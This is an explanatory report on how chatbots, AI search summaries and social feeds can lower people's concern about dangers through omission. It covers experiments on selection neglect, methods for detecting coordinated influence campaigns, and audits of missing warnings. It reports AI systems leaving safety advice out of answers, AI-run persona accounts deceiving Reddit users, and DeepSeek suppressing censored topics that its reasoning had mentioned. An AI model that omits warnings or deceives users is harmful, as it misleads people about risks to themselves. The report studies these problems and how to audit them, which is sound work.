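The UBI result, 0.034 SD, probably understates how much a chatbot could influence someone who comes to it with a worry, because most of the treated group rarely or never encountered the topic. A person who asks whether a lump is dangerous, or whether to leave before a storm, has already raised the topic and wants a full answer. The social media test and the open conversation about UBI are closer to that situation, and their effects were five to ten times larger.

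It may also be harder to calm worried people than to sway people with a mild opinion about welfare. Worried people have more at stake, so they may ask a doctor or a neighbour too. Reassurance contradicts what they feel, and Jakesch and colleagues found that people were three times as likely to notice a slant when it opposed their view. But a frightened person may badly want reassurance, unlike someone writing about standardised tests. None of these experiments shows which tendency is stronger.

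Even in the social media test, the chatbot had instructions to drop the advocacy if a user expressed personal distress, and never to play down a user's own bad experience. This was ethically right, but the test therefore avoided the people who matter most here. It measured opinions about a risk to people in general rather than fear for oneself or one's child.

Chatbots can fail distressed people without any hidden instruction. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers to mental health questions were more likely to leave out important information when the question contained a long personal account or expressed strong distress. Real requests for help are often like this, unlike a tester's short, calm questions. The findings don't cover how people reacted to the answers, but a person who gets no safety advice may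 reasonably conclude that none was needed.

### The untested case

Omitting harms may be the easiest way for a chatbot to lower concern, but none of these experiments tested omission separately on human users. Velez and colleagues' social media instruction combined it with active praise, so their results don't isolate its effect. In the other experiments, the chatbot or writing assistant always added something that an alert user could in principle object to, such as an argument or a sales pitch. An answer that only lacks a warning gives users nothing to object to, and people are generally poor at drawing conclusions from missing information.

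*Remembered as Brief* (2026) comes close to testing this but uses simulated readers. Some chatbots remember that a user prefers short answers, and the worry was that they would then cut information the user needed for a decision. A language model played a non-expert who read the answer and made a plan. In the baseline condition 20% of its plans were harmful, compared with 23% in one of the test conditions. The other differences were small enough to be chance.

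The simulated reader could fill many gaps from its own knowledge, which a person asking about an unfamiliar danger often can't do. It also became less confident after some answers that were only a few words long. A human reader would get no such hint that something was missing from a fluent, full-length answer that left out one fact.

Researchers could test this with a chatbot that answers questions about an invented hazard but leaves out the most serious risk for half the participants. They would measure concern and ask an open question about what, if anything, seemed to be missing. Then they would make the hazard worse and measure concern again, to see whether the omission had made people less responsive. Inventing the hazard would let researchers withhold the warning without endangering anyone, although people might take an invented hazard less seriously than a real one.

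## Why is missing information hard to notice?

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding bad news shouldn't work. If people know that a company has tested its product but won't publish the results, they can assume the results were bad. Experiments show that people only partly draw this conclusion, and that many never think about the missing information at all. The experiments tested this reasoning with numbers, dice and coloured balls rather than real dangers, so they don't show how afraid people would be.

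### When silence should be a warning

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can keep quiet about a product's faults but can't lie about them, for example because of truth-in-advertising laws. The customer's best strategy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

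Suppose five companies have each tested a drug and scored its safety from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (very safe), and each got a different score. If they all stay silent, customers can only assume the average, 3, so the companies with a 4 or a 5 will publish. Customers now know that the silent companies scored 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the company with a 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and customers can infer from its silence that its drug is the most dangerous.

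This works only if publishing costs little and customers can trust the published scores and follow the reasoning. They must also know that the company has a result to hide. Suppose five more companies never tested their drugs, which are just as safe on average, and customers can't tell which companies these are. A company with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for one of them. The seven silent companies have an average score of (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6, so even a perfectly logical customer would rate the most dangerous drug at 2.6.

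People who ask a chatbot about a drug usually can't treat its silence about a risk as bad news, because they don't know whether there is anything to warn them about. Smokers in 1953 had the same problem with R.J. Reynolds' silence about Claude Teague's review of the cancer evidence, because they didn't know the review existed.

### People who hide things but don't suspect others

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument under conditions where it should have held. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could either reveal the number truthfully or say nothing, and another player, the receiver, then had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. All 324 participants knew these rules, so a receiver who saw no number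 knew the sender was hiding one.

Senders revealed more than 90% of the 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When a sender stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.3 on average. That was too high, although the theoretical prediction of 1 would have been too low, since senders also hid many 2s and a few higher numbers. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the guesses averaged 3.4.

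Senders understood the situation better than receivers did. Jin and colleagues found that senders' predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average. In some sessions people switched between the two roles, and even after hiding low numbers as senders, they still trusted silence too much as receivers. Making a guess worth ten times as much money didn't help receivers either.

### Numbers that never come to mind

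Those receivers at least saw a blank space showing that something was missing. A news feed that omits a warning has no gap, because other posts fill the screen. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested a situation closer to the news feed at the University of Bonn.

Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the numbers and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only when needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

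In one task, people estimated the average of six numbers. Those who guessed "above" saw only 150, 110, 150 and 110. Each of the two missing numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, which averages 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer in this group was 120, compared with 110 in a group whose screens showed a 70 in place of each missing number.

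Selection neglect means drawing conclusions as if nothing had been filtered out. In this experiment, about half of the participants followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

When Enke asked people directly what numbers below or above 100 would average, almost 80% got it right, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of them. People also neglected missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up, even though the missing ones were just as easy to work out. Someone busy making sense of a long, detailed answer may therefore be less likely to wonder what it leaves out.

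### Learning only from success

Selection neglect can make people too optimistic when the missing information is about failures. In *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023), 192 people in Berlin decided whether to invest in projects. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, but participants could see only one die. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was profitable on average only when the visible die showed 9 or 10, which happens 20% of the time.

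Participants could also look up how other people's projects had turned out. One group saw the results of every project. Another saw only the projects that others, who had looked at a different die, had chosen to invest in. Since people tend to invest when their die is high, these projects succeeded more often than average.

In the last five rounds, people who could see every project invested 28% of the time, while those who saw only the chosen projects invested 36%. In another group, half of each person's information came from a computer that could see all three dice and invested only in winners. These people knew how the computer chose, yet they invested 42% of the time. Removing the failures more thoroughly made people more optimistic, although it should have made them more suspicious of the record.

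The experiment doesn't show that people would be equally careless about a threat to their health. They might look harder for bad news if more than a few euros were at stake. But the participants had a full description of how the dice worked, and people reading about a real danger seldom have anything comparable.

### How much calm a missing warning can produce

A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading silence can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is present. An honest channel issues a warning 80% of the time when the danger is present and 5% of the time when it isn't. Suppose someone then secretly removes 90% of both true and false warnings. The results in 10,000 such cases would be as follows.

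| | Honest channel | 90% of warnings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger present, warning | 800 | 80 |
| Danger present, silence | 200 | 920 |
| No danger, warning | 450 | 45 |
| No danger, silence | 8,550 | 8,955 |
| Chance of danger after silence | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 64% | 64% |

Silence from the honest channel lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 200/(200 + 8,550), or 2.3%. With the filter, silence lowers it only to 920/(920 + 8,955), or 9.3%. A reader who doesn't know about the filter will still believe 2.3%, and will therefore underestimate the chance of danger by a factor of about four.

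Checking the accuracy of the remaining warnings wouldn't expose the filter, because 64% of them are correct with or without it. A reader could only notice that there are fewer warnings. Someone who followed 20 unrelated dangers of this kind would get no warnings at all 7% of the time from the honest channel and 78% of the time from the filtered one. If they initially thought there was a 1% chance that a filter existed, getting no warnings about any of the 20 dangers should raise that to about 10%. But they would need to know how often an honest channel issues warnings. Otherwise, they could reasonably conclude that the world had become safer.

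### When other people look calm

People also judge a danger by how others react to it. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came through a vent in the wall. The smoke thickened until it filled the room, according to a textbook account from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

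Most of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Others shared the room with people secretly working for the researchers, who had instructions to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on writing. Only one of these ten students reported the smoke, according to a passage quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes.

Ten students is a very small group, and bystanders are often less passive than this. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings from three places, which found that someone intervened in about 90% of real public conflicts, and that this was most likely when many people were around. But a fight is usually an obvious danger, while smoke from a vent might be harmless, and nobody had told the people in the videos to look unconcerned. The smoke experiment is therefore more relevant when a danger is hard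 to interpret and people most need to know what others think.

The students could see the smoke, but they saw no sign that other people were worried about it. The same thing can happen without actors if people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, because each person's apparent calm makes the danger look less serious to the others.

A feed could also make people misjudge each other's concern while showing only genuine posts. For example, 60 of a user's 100 friends might be worried about a new chemical plant and the other 40 calm, with each friend posting about it once. If the feed hides three-quarters of the worried posts, the user sees 15 worried posts and 40 calm ones. A user who ignores the missing posts, as many of Enke's participants ignored the missing numbers, will conclude that only 27% of their friends are worried. Some of the worried friends may also conclude that few others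 are worried and stop posting, which would make the plant seem even less alarming.

The smoke experiment supports this only indirectly, since it measured whether students reported the smoke rather than how worried they thought the others were.

### Feedback on what was missing

Quick, specific feedback can teach people to be suspicious of silence. Jin and colleagues told 90 of their participants the secret number after every round. When senders stayed silent, the receivers in this group guessed 1.9 on average, instead of 2.3, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. People learned much more slowly when they received only overall figures on what senders had hidden.

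Some of Enke's participants did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each one, but this feedback didn't reduce their neglect in the tasks that followed. They had far less practice than the people in the other experiment. They also never saw the missing numbers, so they could have blamed their mistakes on bad luck.

Feedback on real dangers is often worse than in either experiment. For example, a patient whose chatbot leaves out a side effect may never connect the drug with the symptoms.

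### Knowing about the filter

Telling people in general terms that some information is missing may do very little. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) asked three groups of 62 students in Valencia to guess whether an urn of 100 red and blue balls contained 10, 40 or 60 red ones, which were equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed every red ball it had drawn, but each blue one only 10% of the time.

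| What students knew | How often they guessed 60 red balls | Students who won the prize for a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Neither | 56.6% | 38.7% |

A third of the urns should contain 60 red balls, and students who knew the filter's exact rule guessed that number about a third of the time. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed it far more often, and their guesses did not differ significantly from those of students who knew nothing about the filter.

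The students who didn't know the rule also missed a strong clue. They often saw almost only red balls, although no urn was more than 60% red. López-Pérez and colleagues found that these students still grew more confident from round to round, and were about as confident as those who knew the rule. A standard notice that a chatbot's answers may be incomplete resembles the vague version, because it doesn't specify what kinds of information are likely to be missing.

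Enke's hint was also vague, but it worked better, perhaps because his participants already knew the rule and only needed reminding. Prompts helped less with a harder problem. In an online experiment with 1,000 people, Barron and colleagues tried leading questions about the dice game and, separately, a table showing how many projects earlier participants had chosen. Neither made people less naive. Using two dice instead of three reduced the bias, but most of it remained.

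The warning example shows that even perfect knowledge of a filter can only help readers so much. The next table gives the probability readers would assign to the danger, averaged over cases with and without a warning.

| | Danger present | No danger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest channel | 51.7% | 5.4% | 46.3 points |
| Filtered channel, reader unaware | 7.2% | 2.6% | 4.6 points |
| Filtered channel, reader aware | 13.7% | 9.6% | 4.1 points |

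Readers who know about the filter are more worried than those who don't, but because they don't know which warnings are missing, they are almost equally worried whether or not the danger is there. In the equation C = a + bH, knowing about the filter raises a, the concern people feel without any danger, but it doesn't restore b, how much their concern rises with the danger.

### A second source

Another source can restore that responsiveness by supplying the missing warnings. If readers of the filtered channel also followed an honest source that detected dangers independently, they would get at least one warning in 81.6% of the cases where the danger was present, up from 8%. Adding any number of sources that took all their news from the filtered channel would leave the figure at 8%.

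People also have to take the second source seriously. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants saw the estimates of two others who had done the same task, and could then revise their own. They mostly kept their own, even when the others' estimates differed. The others had received the same filtered numbers, so their estimates contained no new facts. A second source may be more persuasive if it provides the missing warning with evidence readers can check than if it only disagrees.

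## Can investigators detect coordinated campaigns that calm or distract?

A second source helps only if it is independent, and one office running a hundred accounts can pass them off as a hundred sources. In coordinated influence, accounts or outlets act together while posing as independent. They could assure people that a chemical plant is safe, or flood their feeds with other subjects whenever someone reports a leak. Running many accounts leaves traces, and investigators have exposed a good number of these groups. But their methods also flag many innocent users, and are unlikely to expose a platform that simply shows warnings to fewer people.

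### From shared posts to suspicious clusters

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers on the subject. In the most common approach, investigators first choose which accounts to examine, often the most active ones. They then link any two accounts that do the same thing, such as reposting the same message, sharing the same web address or publishing nearly identical text. The two accounts don't have to follow each other or communicate, so the approach is useful against people who hide their connection.

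The simplest measure of how strongly two accounts are linked is how often they did the same thing. Other measures give less weight to popular items, since thousands of strangers may share a famous headline. Many methods also require the accounts to act within a set time of each other, which ranges from one second to a week in the papers that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed. Investigators then remove the weak links and use software to look for groups of accounts with unusually strong links to one another.

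Suppose three accounts shared the same 12 articles about the safety of a chemical plant, each time within two minutes of one another. One coincidence would mean little, but 12 would produce strong links between the accounts, which would show up as a cluster.

A cluster of coordinated accounts doesn't prove that anyone is deceiving the public. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) points out that activists often coordinate openly. Conversely, a single fake account can mislead people without coordinating with anybody. A cluster also doesn't have to consist of bots, according to *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). Public agencies coordinate during emergencies, too. If 50 local councils reposted a flood warning within minutes, they could look like a campaign, and a platform that automatically hid such clusters would hide the warning.

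Companies disagree about which clusters of accounts break their rules. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay away, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they had not used fake accounts or tried to mislead Facebook users. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network, as an influence operation. Reddit noticed the network's low-quality, one-sided posts but did not think they broke its rules.

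To learn who is behind a cluster, investigators need other evidence. A platform can check where accounts log in from, but outsiders have access to much less data. *Gaming public opinion* (Zhang, Hoja and Latimore, 2023), a report on covert Chinese operations, lists only three public sources: platforms' own disclosures, occasional leaks of government documents, and procurement contracts, which often disappear once someone draws attention to them. Most American platforms had announced finding such operations, but only Twitter and Meta had released the underlying data, and by 2022–23 they were releasing less and less of it.

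### How often the methods are right

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested detection on 26 known operations, using data that also included ordinary accounts. They scored each attempt with F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags. A perfect score is 1. If a method flags as many accounts as the operation has, an F1 of 0.62 means 62% of its flags are correct and it has found 62% of the operation's accounts.

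The best of 20 earlier methods had a median score of 0.39. The new method reached 0.62 on its best type of evidence, reposts of the same post, but the researchers had to tell it how many accounts to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't know. The 0.39 also overstates performance, because it counts only the cluster that best matched the known operation. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled seven types of evidence, the median share of flagged accounts that belonged to the operation was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they allowed for chance.

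People often act alike by coincidence. Two strangers may share a story within minutes of each other because it has just come out, or post at the same hours because both look at their phones over lunch. The researchers compared four ways of estimating how much coincidence to expect. When they allowed for the way each item's popularity rose and fell, their theory predicted easy detection in 36% of cases, where a case is one operation examined through one type of evidence. When they ignored both popularity and daily routines, it predicted easy detection in 84%. The cruder estimates picked out the known operations better but also made ordinary accounts look more coordinated than they were.

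Almost any dataset seems to contain a suspicious-looking cluster. Under one of the four estimates, the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible in 36 cases. Software that searched for dense clusters found an unusually dense one in 34 of them, but only 11 of those clusters contained clearly more accounts from the real operation than a random selection would. Iannucci and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues, who re-examined earlier signs that different states had coordinated their campaigns. The statistical evidence disappeared once they added ordinary accounts for comparison.

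Even these scores may be too optimistic. The 26 operations had all been caught, and Iannucci and colleagues suspect that better-hidden accounts are missing from the data, much as failed projects were missing from the records in the dice experiment. The data also had only a limited sample of ordinary accounts' posts, which may have made the operations stand out more than they would on a real site.

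### Small groups in large crowds

Coordinated accounts are usually a tiny share of a site's users, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million accounts are coordinated, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 coordinated accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones.

| | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts | Share that is coordinated |
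|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged once | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged again by a second, independent test | 810 | 100 | 89% |

A platform that banned everyone in the second row would silence 11 innocent people for each coordinated account it removed. The detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary account in a thousand for half of its flags to be right.

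The second test improves the result this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's mistakes. Fans of a band share the same links and post the same slogans, so two tests of behaviour would tend to flag the same fans by mistake. Login records or a leaked document would help more, because they are a different kind of evidence.

Smaller groups are also harder to detect. Iannucci and colleagues calculated how closely synchronised a group must be before fast software can detect it. For a small group in a large crowd, the threshold is √n/(k − 1), where n is the total number of accounts and k is the size of the group. For 1,000 coordinated accounts among a million, the threshold is about 1, which means that about 22% of pairs in the group are more closely synchronised than 95% of unrelated pairs. For 100 coordinated accounts among a million, the threshold is about 10, and the share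 of pairs rises to 76%.

The average strength in the 26 operations was between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on the allowance for chance. By this measure, a typical group of 1,000 might or might not stand out among a million accounts, while a typical group of 100 would not. Checking every possible group could detect weaker signals, but there are far too many to check. The formula assumes that the group's members all behave alike and that software can compare every pair of accounts, so it is only a rough guide for real sites.

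### What AI changes

Language models remove one of the easiest clues to coordination, repeated text. A person with 100 accounts might once have pasted the same reassurance into all of them, but a model can write it 100 ways, each in the voice of a different invented person. Varied wording alone would not defeat the test that Iannucci and colleagues used, which examines what accounts share and when. But software can also spread its posts over the day and imitate ordinary people's routines. It can even make the same point without using a common link or hashtag, which would leave nothing to connect the accounts.

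Investigators can respond by combining several types of evidence. In theory, four equally useful and independent types would let them detect synchrony half as strong. But pairs of accounts in the 26 operations typically shared only one or two types of action, so combining them helped less. The combined evidence was also worse at identifying individual members.

Operators have started to automate account activity and conversations as well as writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign whose accounts asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several social networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot to draw in young men in Indonesia. The agency wanted money, but a similar arrangement could reassure worried people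 one at a time.

A secret experiment on Reddit suggests that ordinary users may not recognise such accounts. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,000 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users did not uncover the experiment. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the users the following month.

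The researchers wrote in a draft of their results that users had never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, though some people may have suspected it without saying so. Reddit's chief legal officer said afterwards that the company had detected many of the accounts, but the experiment still ran for months. The comments were also on topic, as a soothing reply to a worried person would be.

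### Operators who reported on themselves

AI also creates a new kind of evidence, because people who use a company's chatbot to run a campaign leave the company a record of their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one whose accounts OpenAI had banned.

The Russian operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. Reports on completed work also exposed the Zhanggong propaganda office. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) described a similar case, in which a user associated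 with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI inferred from the requests that there was a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

Standard detection methods, such as searching for AI-written text or synchronised accounts, would probably have missed much of the Russian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre that the operatives set up to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what the centre published was these employees' own research.

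The operatives also told their superiors that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. But OpenAI found that the operatives also took credit for events they did not cause, so their reports are better evidence of what they attempted than of what they achieved.

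The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, using the names of seven invented journalists. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Some of the outlets had much larger audiences, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, though that does not show how many people read the articles. According to NPR, OpenAI found that planting stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Methods for detecting networks of accounts therefore target what may be the less effective tactic.

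Investigators can sometimes expose a campaign's false claims just by asking the people it names. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute.

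AI companies' records can provide evidence of a campaign only while its operators keep using models from a company that monitors for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of operators appeared to be using several companies' models, so each company may see only part of a campaign. An operator who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with any of these companies.

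None of these campaigns tried to calm people about a danger. One cluster of accounts that OpenAI linked to China tried to increase concern by claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The tools for finding coordinated accounts should work on soothing posts too, because they rely on how accounts behave rather than the tone of their posts. But investigations often begin with a complaint, and reassuring comments probably attract fewer complaints than hostile ones.

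### A platform needs no fake accounts

People who run covert campaigns struggle to get anyone to see their material. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI could help them produce more content but did not solve this distribution problem. A platform doesn't have this problem because it already decides what millions of people see.

The methods in this section find activity that someone has added, so they are useful against flooding and staged reassurance but nearly useless against omission and quiet changes in ranking. A platform can weaken a warning by ranking it lower. The same accounts would still share it at the same times, so the network of links between them could look the same as before. A chatbot can also leave a risk out of its answers without creating any accounts.

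Data on reach, meaning how many people saw each post, could fill part of this gap. Suppose a newspaper's warnings about a drug used to bring it 30,000 visits a month from a social network and now bring 12,000. The invented figures below show two possible reasons for the drop.

| | Times the network showed the warnings | Share of showings that led to a visit | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
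| After, if readers lost interest | 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| After, if the network ranked the warnings lower | 400,000 | 3% | 12,000 |

The newspaper sees the same fall in visits whether the network showed the story less often or readers lost interest, while the network can tell which happened. Even the network's figures might not settle the matter, because a recommender that learns from clicks will show a story less often once readers lose interest. An investigator would also want to know whether showings fell before interest did, and whether anyone had changed the ranking rules at the time.

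The platform holds nearly all of this information. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate the effect of Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 because they had data from Meta. Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments consider making platforms disclose state-backed operations, but a list of fake accounts would not show how the platform ranks genuine ones.

Outsiders could still learn something by pooling their data. If 20 newspapers all lost visits to their stories about one drug, but only from one social network, readers' boredom would be an unlikely explanation. Outsiders could also test the network directly by recording what it shows to volunteers or to accounts they set up.

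## Can audits show what feeds and chatbots leave out?

An audit is a systematic outside test of what a feed or chatbot shows or says. Audits can find omissions, but the auditor first has to decide what should have been included, which is often harder than collecting the data. Several recent audits have found chatbots and search summaries leaving out or weakening important information. Most of these audits covered only a single point in time, though, and dampening can be seen only when a danger changes.

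### Four ways to look from outside

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: software runs accounts that watch, like or skip posts | How a feed reacts to one kind of behaviour at a time | What real people's feeds look like |
| Donated data: people request their own records from a platform and share them | What real users watched, sometimes over years | Controlled comparisons |
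| Browser extensions: volunteers install software that records their feeds | Which posts appeared, and in what order | Phone apps, and people who don't volunteer |
| Fixed questions: auditors put the same questions to a chatbot many times | How answers vary with the wording, language, model or date | Answers to people with a long history on the service |

Simulated users are good at showing what a feed can deliver. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that operates TikTok's phone app, classifies each video and learns which actions bring more videos on a chosen topic. The software got TikTok to deliver twice as much negative content about mental health as in a control run. Because it relentlessly pursued one topic, the result doesn't show how much of this content a typical user gets.

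None of the four methods records the posts that a platform could have shown but didn't, so auditors can find a missing warning only by comparing the feed or answer with something else.

### Missing compared with what?

The obvious way to audit a feed is to compare it with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues used this comparison to show that X's algorithm gave news organisations a smaller share of the feed. But someone who follows no reporters or doctors might miss a warning in both feeds.

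Auditors can also compare one company's product with another's. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four models from China refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five from elsewhere refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so it wasn't just because the Chinese models were worse at answering questions.

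Users can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but an omission within an answer is harder to notice. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model gave an answer that left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law. Comparing models exposed this omission because some of the others didn't share it, but a comparison would not reveal a warning that every company's chatbot left out.

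The same chatbot may also give different answers in different languages. According to *State media control influences large language models* (2026), commercial models were more positive about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus as examples in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. However, a translated question may not mean exactly the same thing as the original. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit in 112 combinations of language and script, cautions that its automatic checks do not prove its translations are equivalent.

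Auditors can detect changes in a chatbot by comparing it with an earlier version, but the earlier version may have been a poor standard. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. A chatbot that never added a disclaimer about drug interactions would look almost normal by comparison. A general disclaimer is also a weak warning, and losing it matters less if the rest of the answer has improved.

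### Lists written by experts

Experts can avoid relying on another flawed product by writing down what a good answer must contain. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Does the Citation Matter?* to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a test for which physicians had written marking criteria. A language model graded the overviews. In an earlier check, it had agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

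The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers content such as key steps, caveats and symptoms that need urgent attention. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than errors. The physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer answers, so some of the gap is due to the overviews' short length.

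These omissions don't necessarily make people too calm. For questions about emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews told people to seek care with appropriate urgency. An overview can also leave out a reassuring point, such as the fact that most cases of a symptom are harmless. An audit for dampening would therefore need to record whether each missing point would have raised or lowered concern.

The standard for what an answer should include is also open to dispute. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and found that only 11% of the AI Overviews advised readers to consult a health professional. But they acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need this advice. A parent who asks how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need it.

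The same audit looked for overviews that simply agreed with the user. The researchers reworded questions such as "Can infants have juice?" to ask whether something was safe or unsafe, and found no evidence that the answers followed the slant of the question. In the code of the results pages, they also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and they often contained material against vaccination or abortion, so Google may have had good reason to hide them.

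### Weakened rather than missing

Counting omissions can miss a warning that is present but too weak to be useful. In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) fixed the required points for each of 157 tasks in English and Bengali before running three models on the tasks. An automated grader that did not know which model wrote each answer classified failed points as missing, wrong, insufficient or only partly met.

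In one task, a user's files suddenly had strange extensions and wouldn't open, which suggests an attack. The English answer from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, included advice to disconnect from the internet at once and leave the files alone. Its Bengali answer didn't mention disconnecting and recommended removing any virus and restoring the system, which could destroy evidence. An omission count would have caught the missing advice to disconnect, but not the advice that could destroy evidence.

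Across all the tasks, the models almost never left out a critical point in either language. But Qwen fell short on 35 of 348 critical points in English and 67 in Bengali, and only 5 of the additional 32 were outright omissions. Gemma 4, another small model, showed a similar pattern, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about equally well in both languages.

Roy found almost nothing missing, while Agnoli and colleagues found a lot. One likely reason is the length of the lists. Roy's had about five points per task, all derived from the request itself, while the physicians' had a median of 12 and included things a patient might not think to ask about. How much an audit finds missing therefore depends heavily on who writes the list.

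### What DeepSeek's reasoning contained

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can also compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had censored articles and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one.

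DeepSeek gave an error message or a blank reply on only 12 topics. On another 72 topics (about 11%), its reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its answer contained none of them. Someone who saw only the answer would get fluent text about something else. This didn't happen with any of the 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

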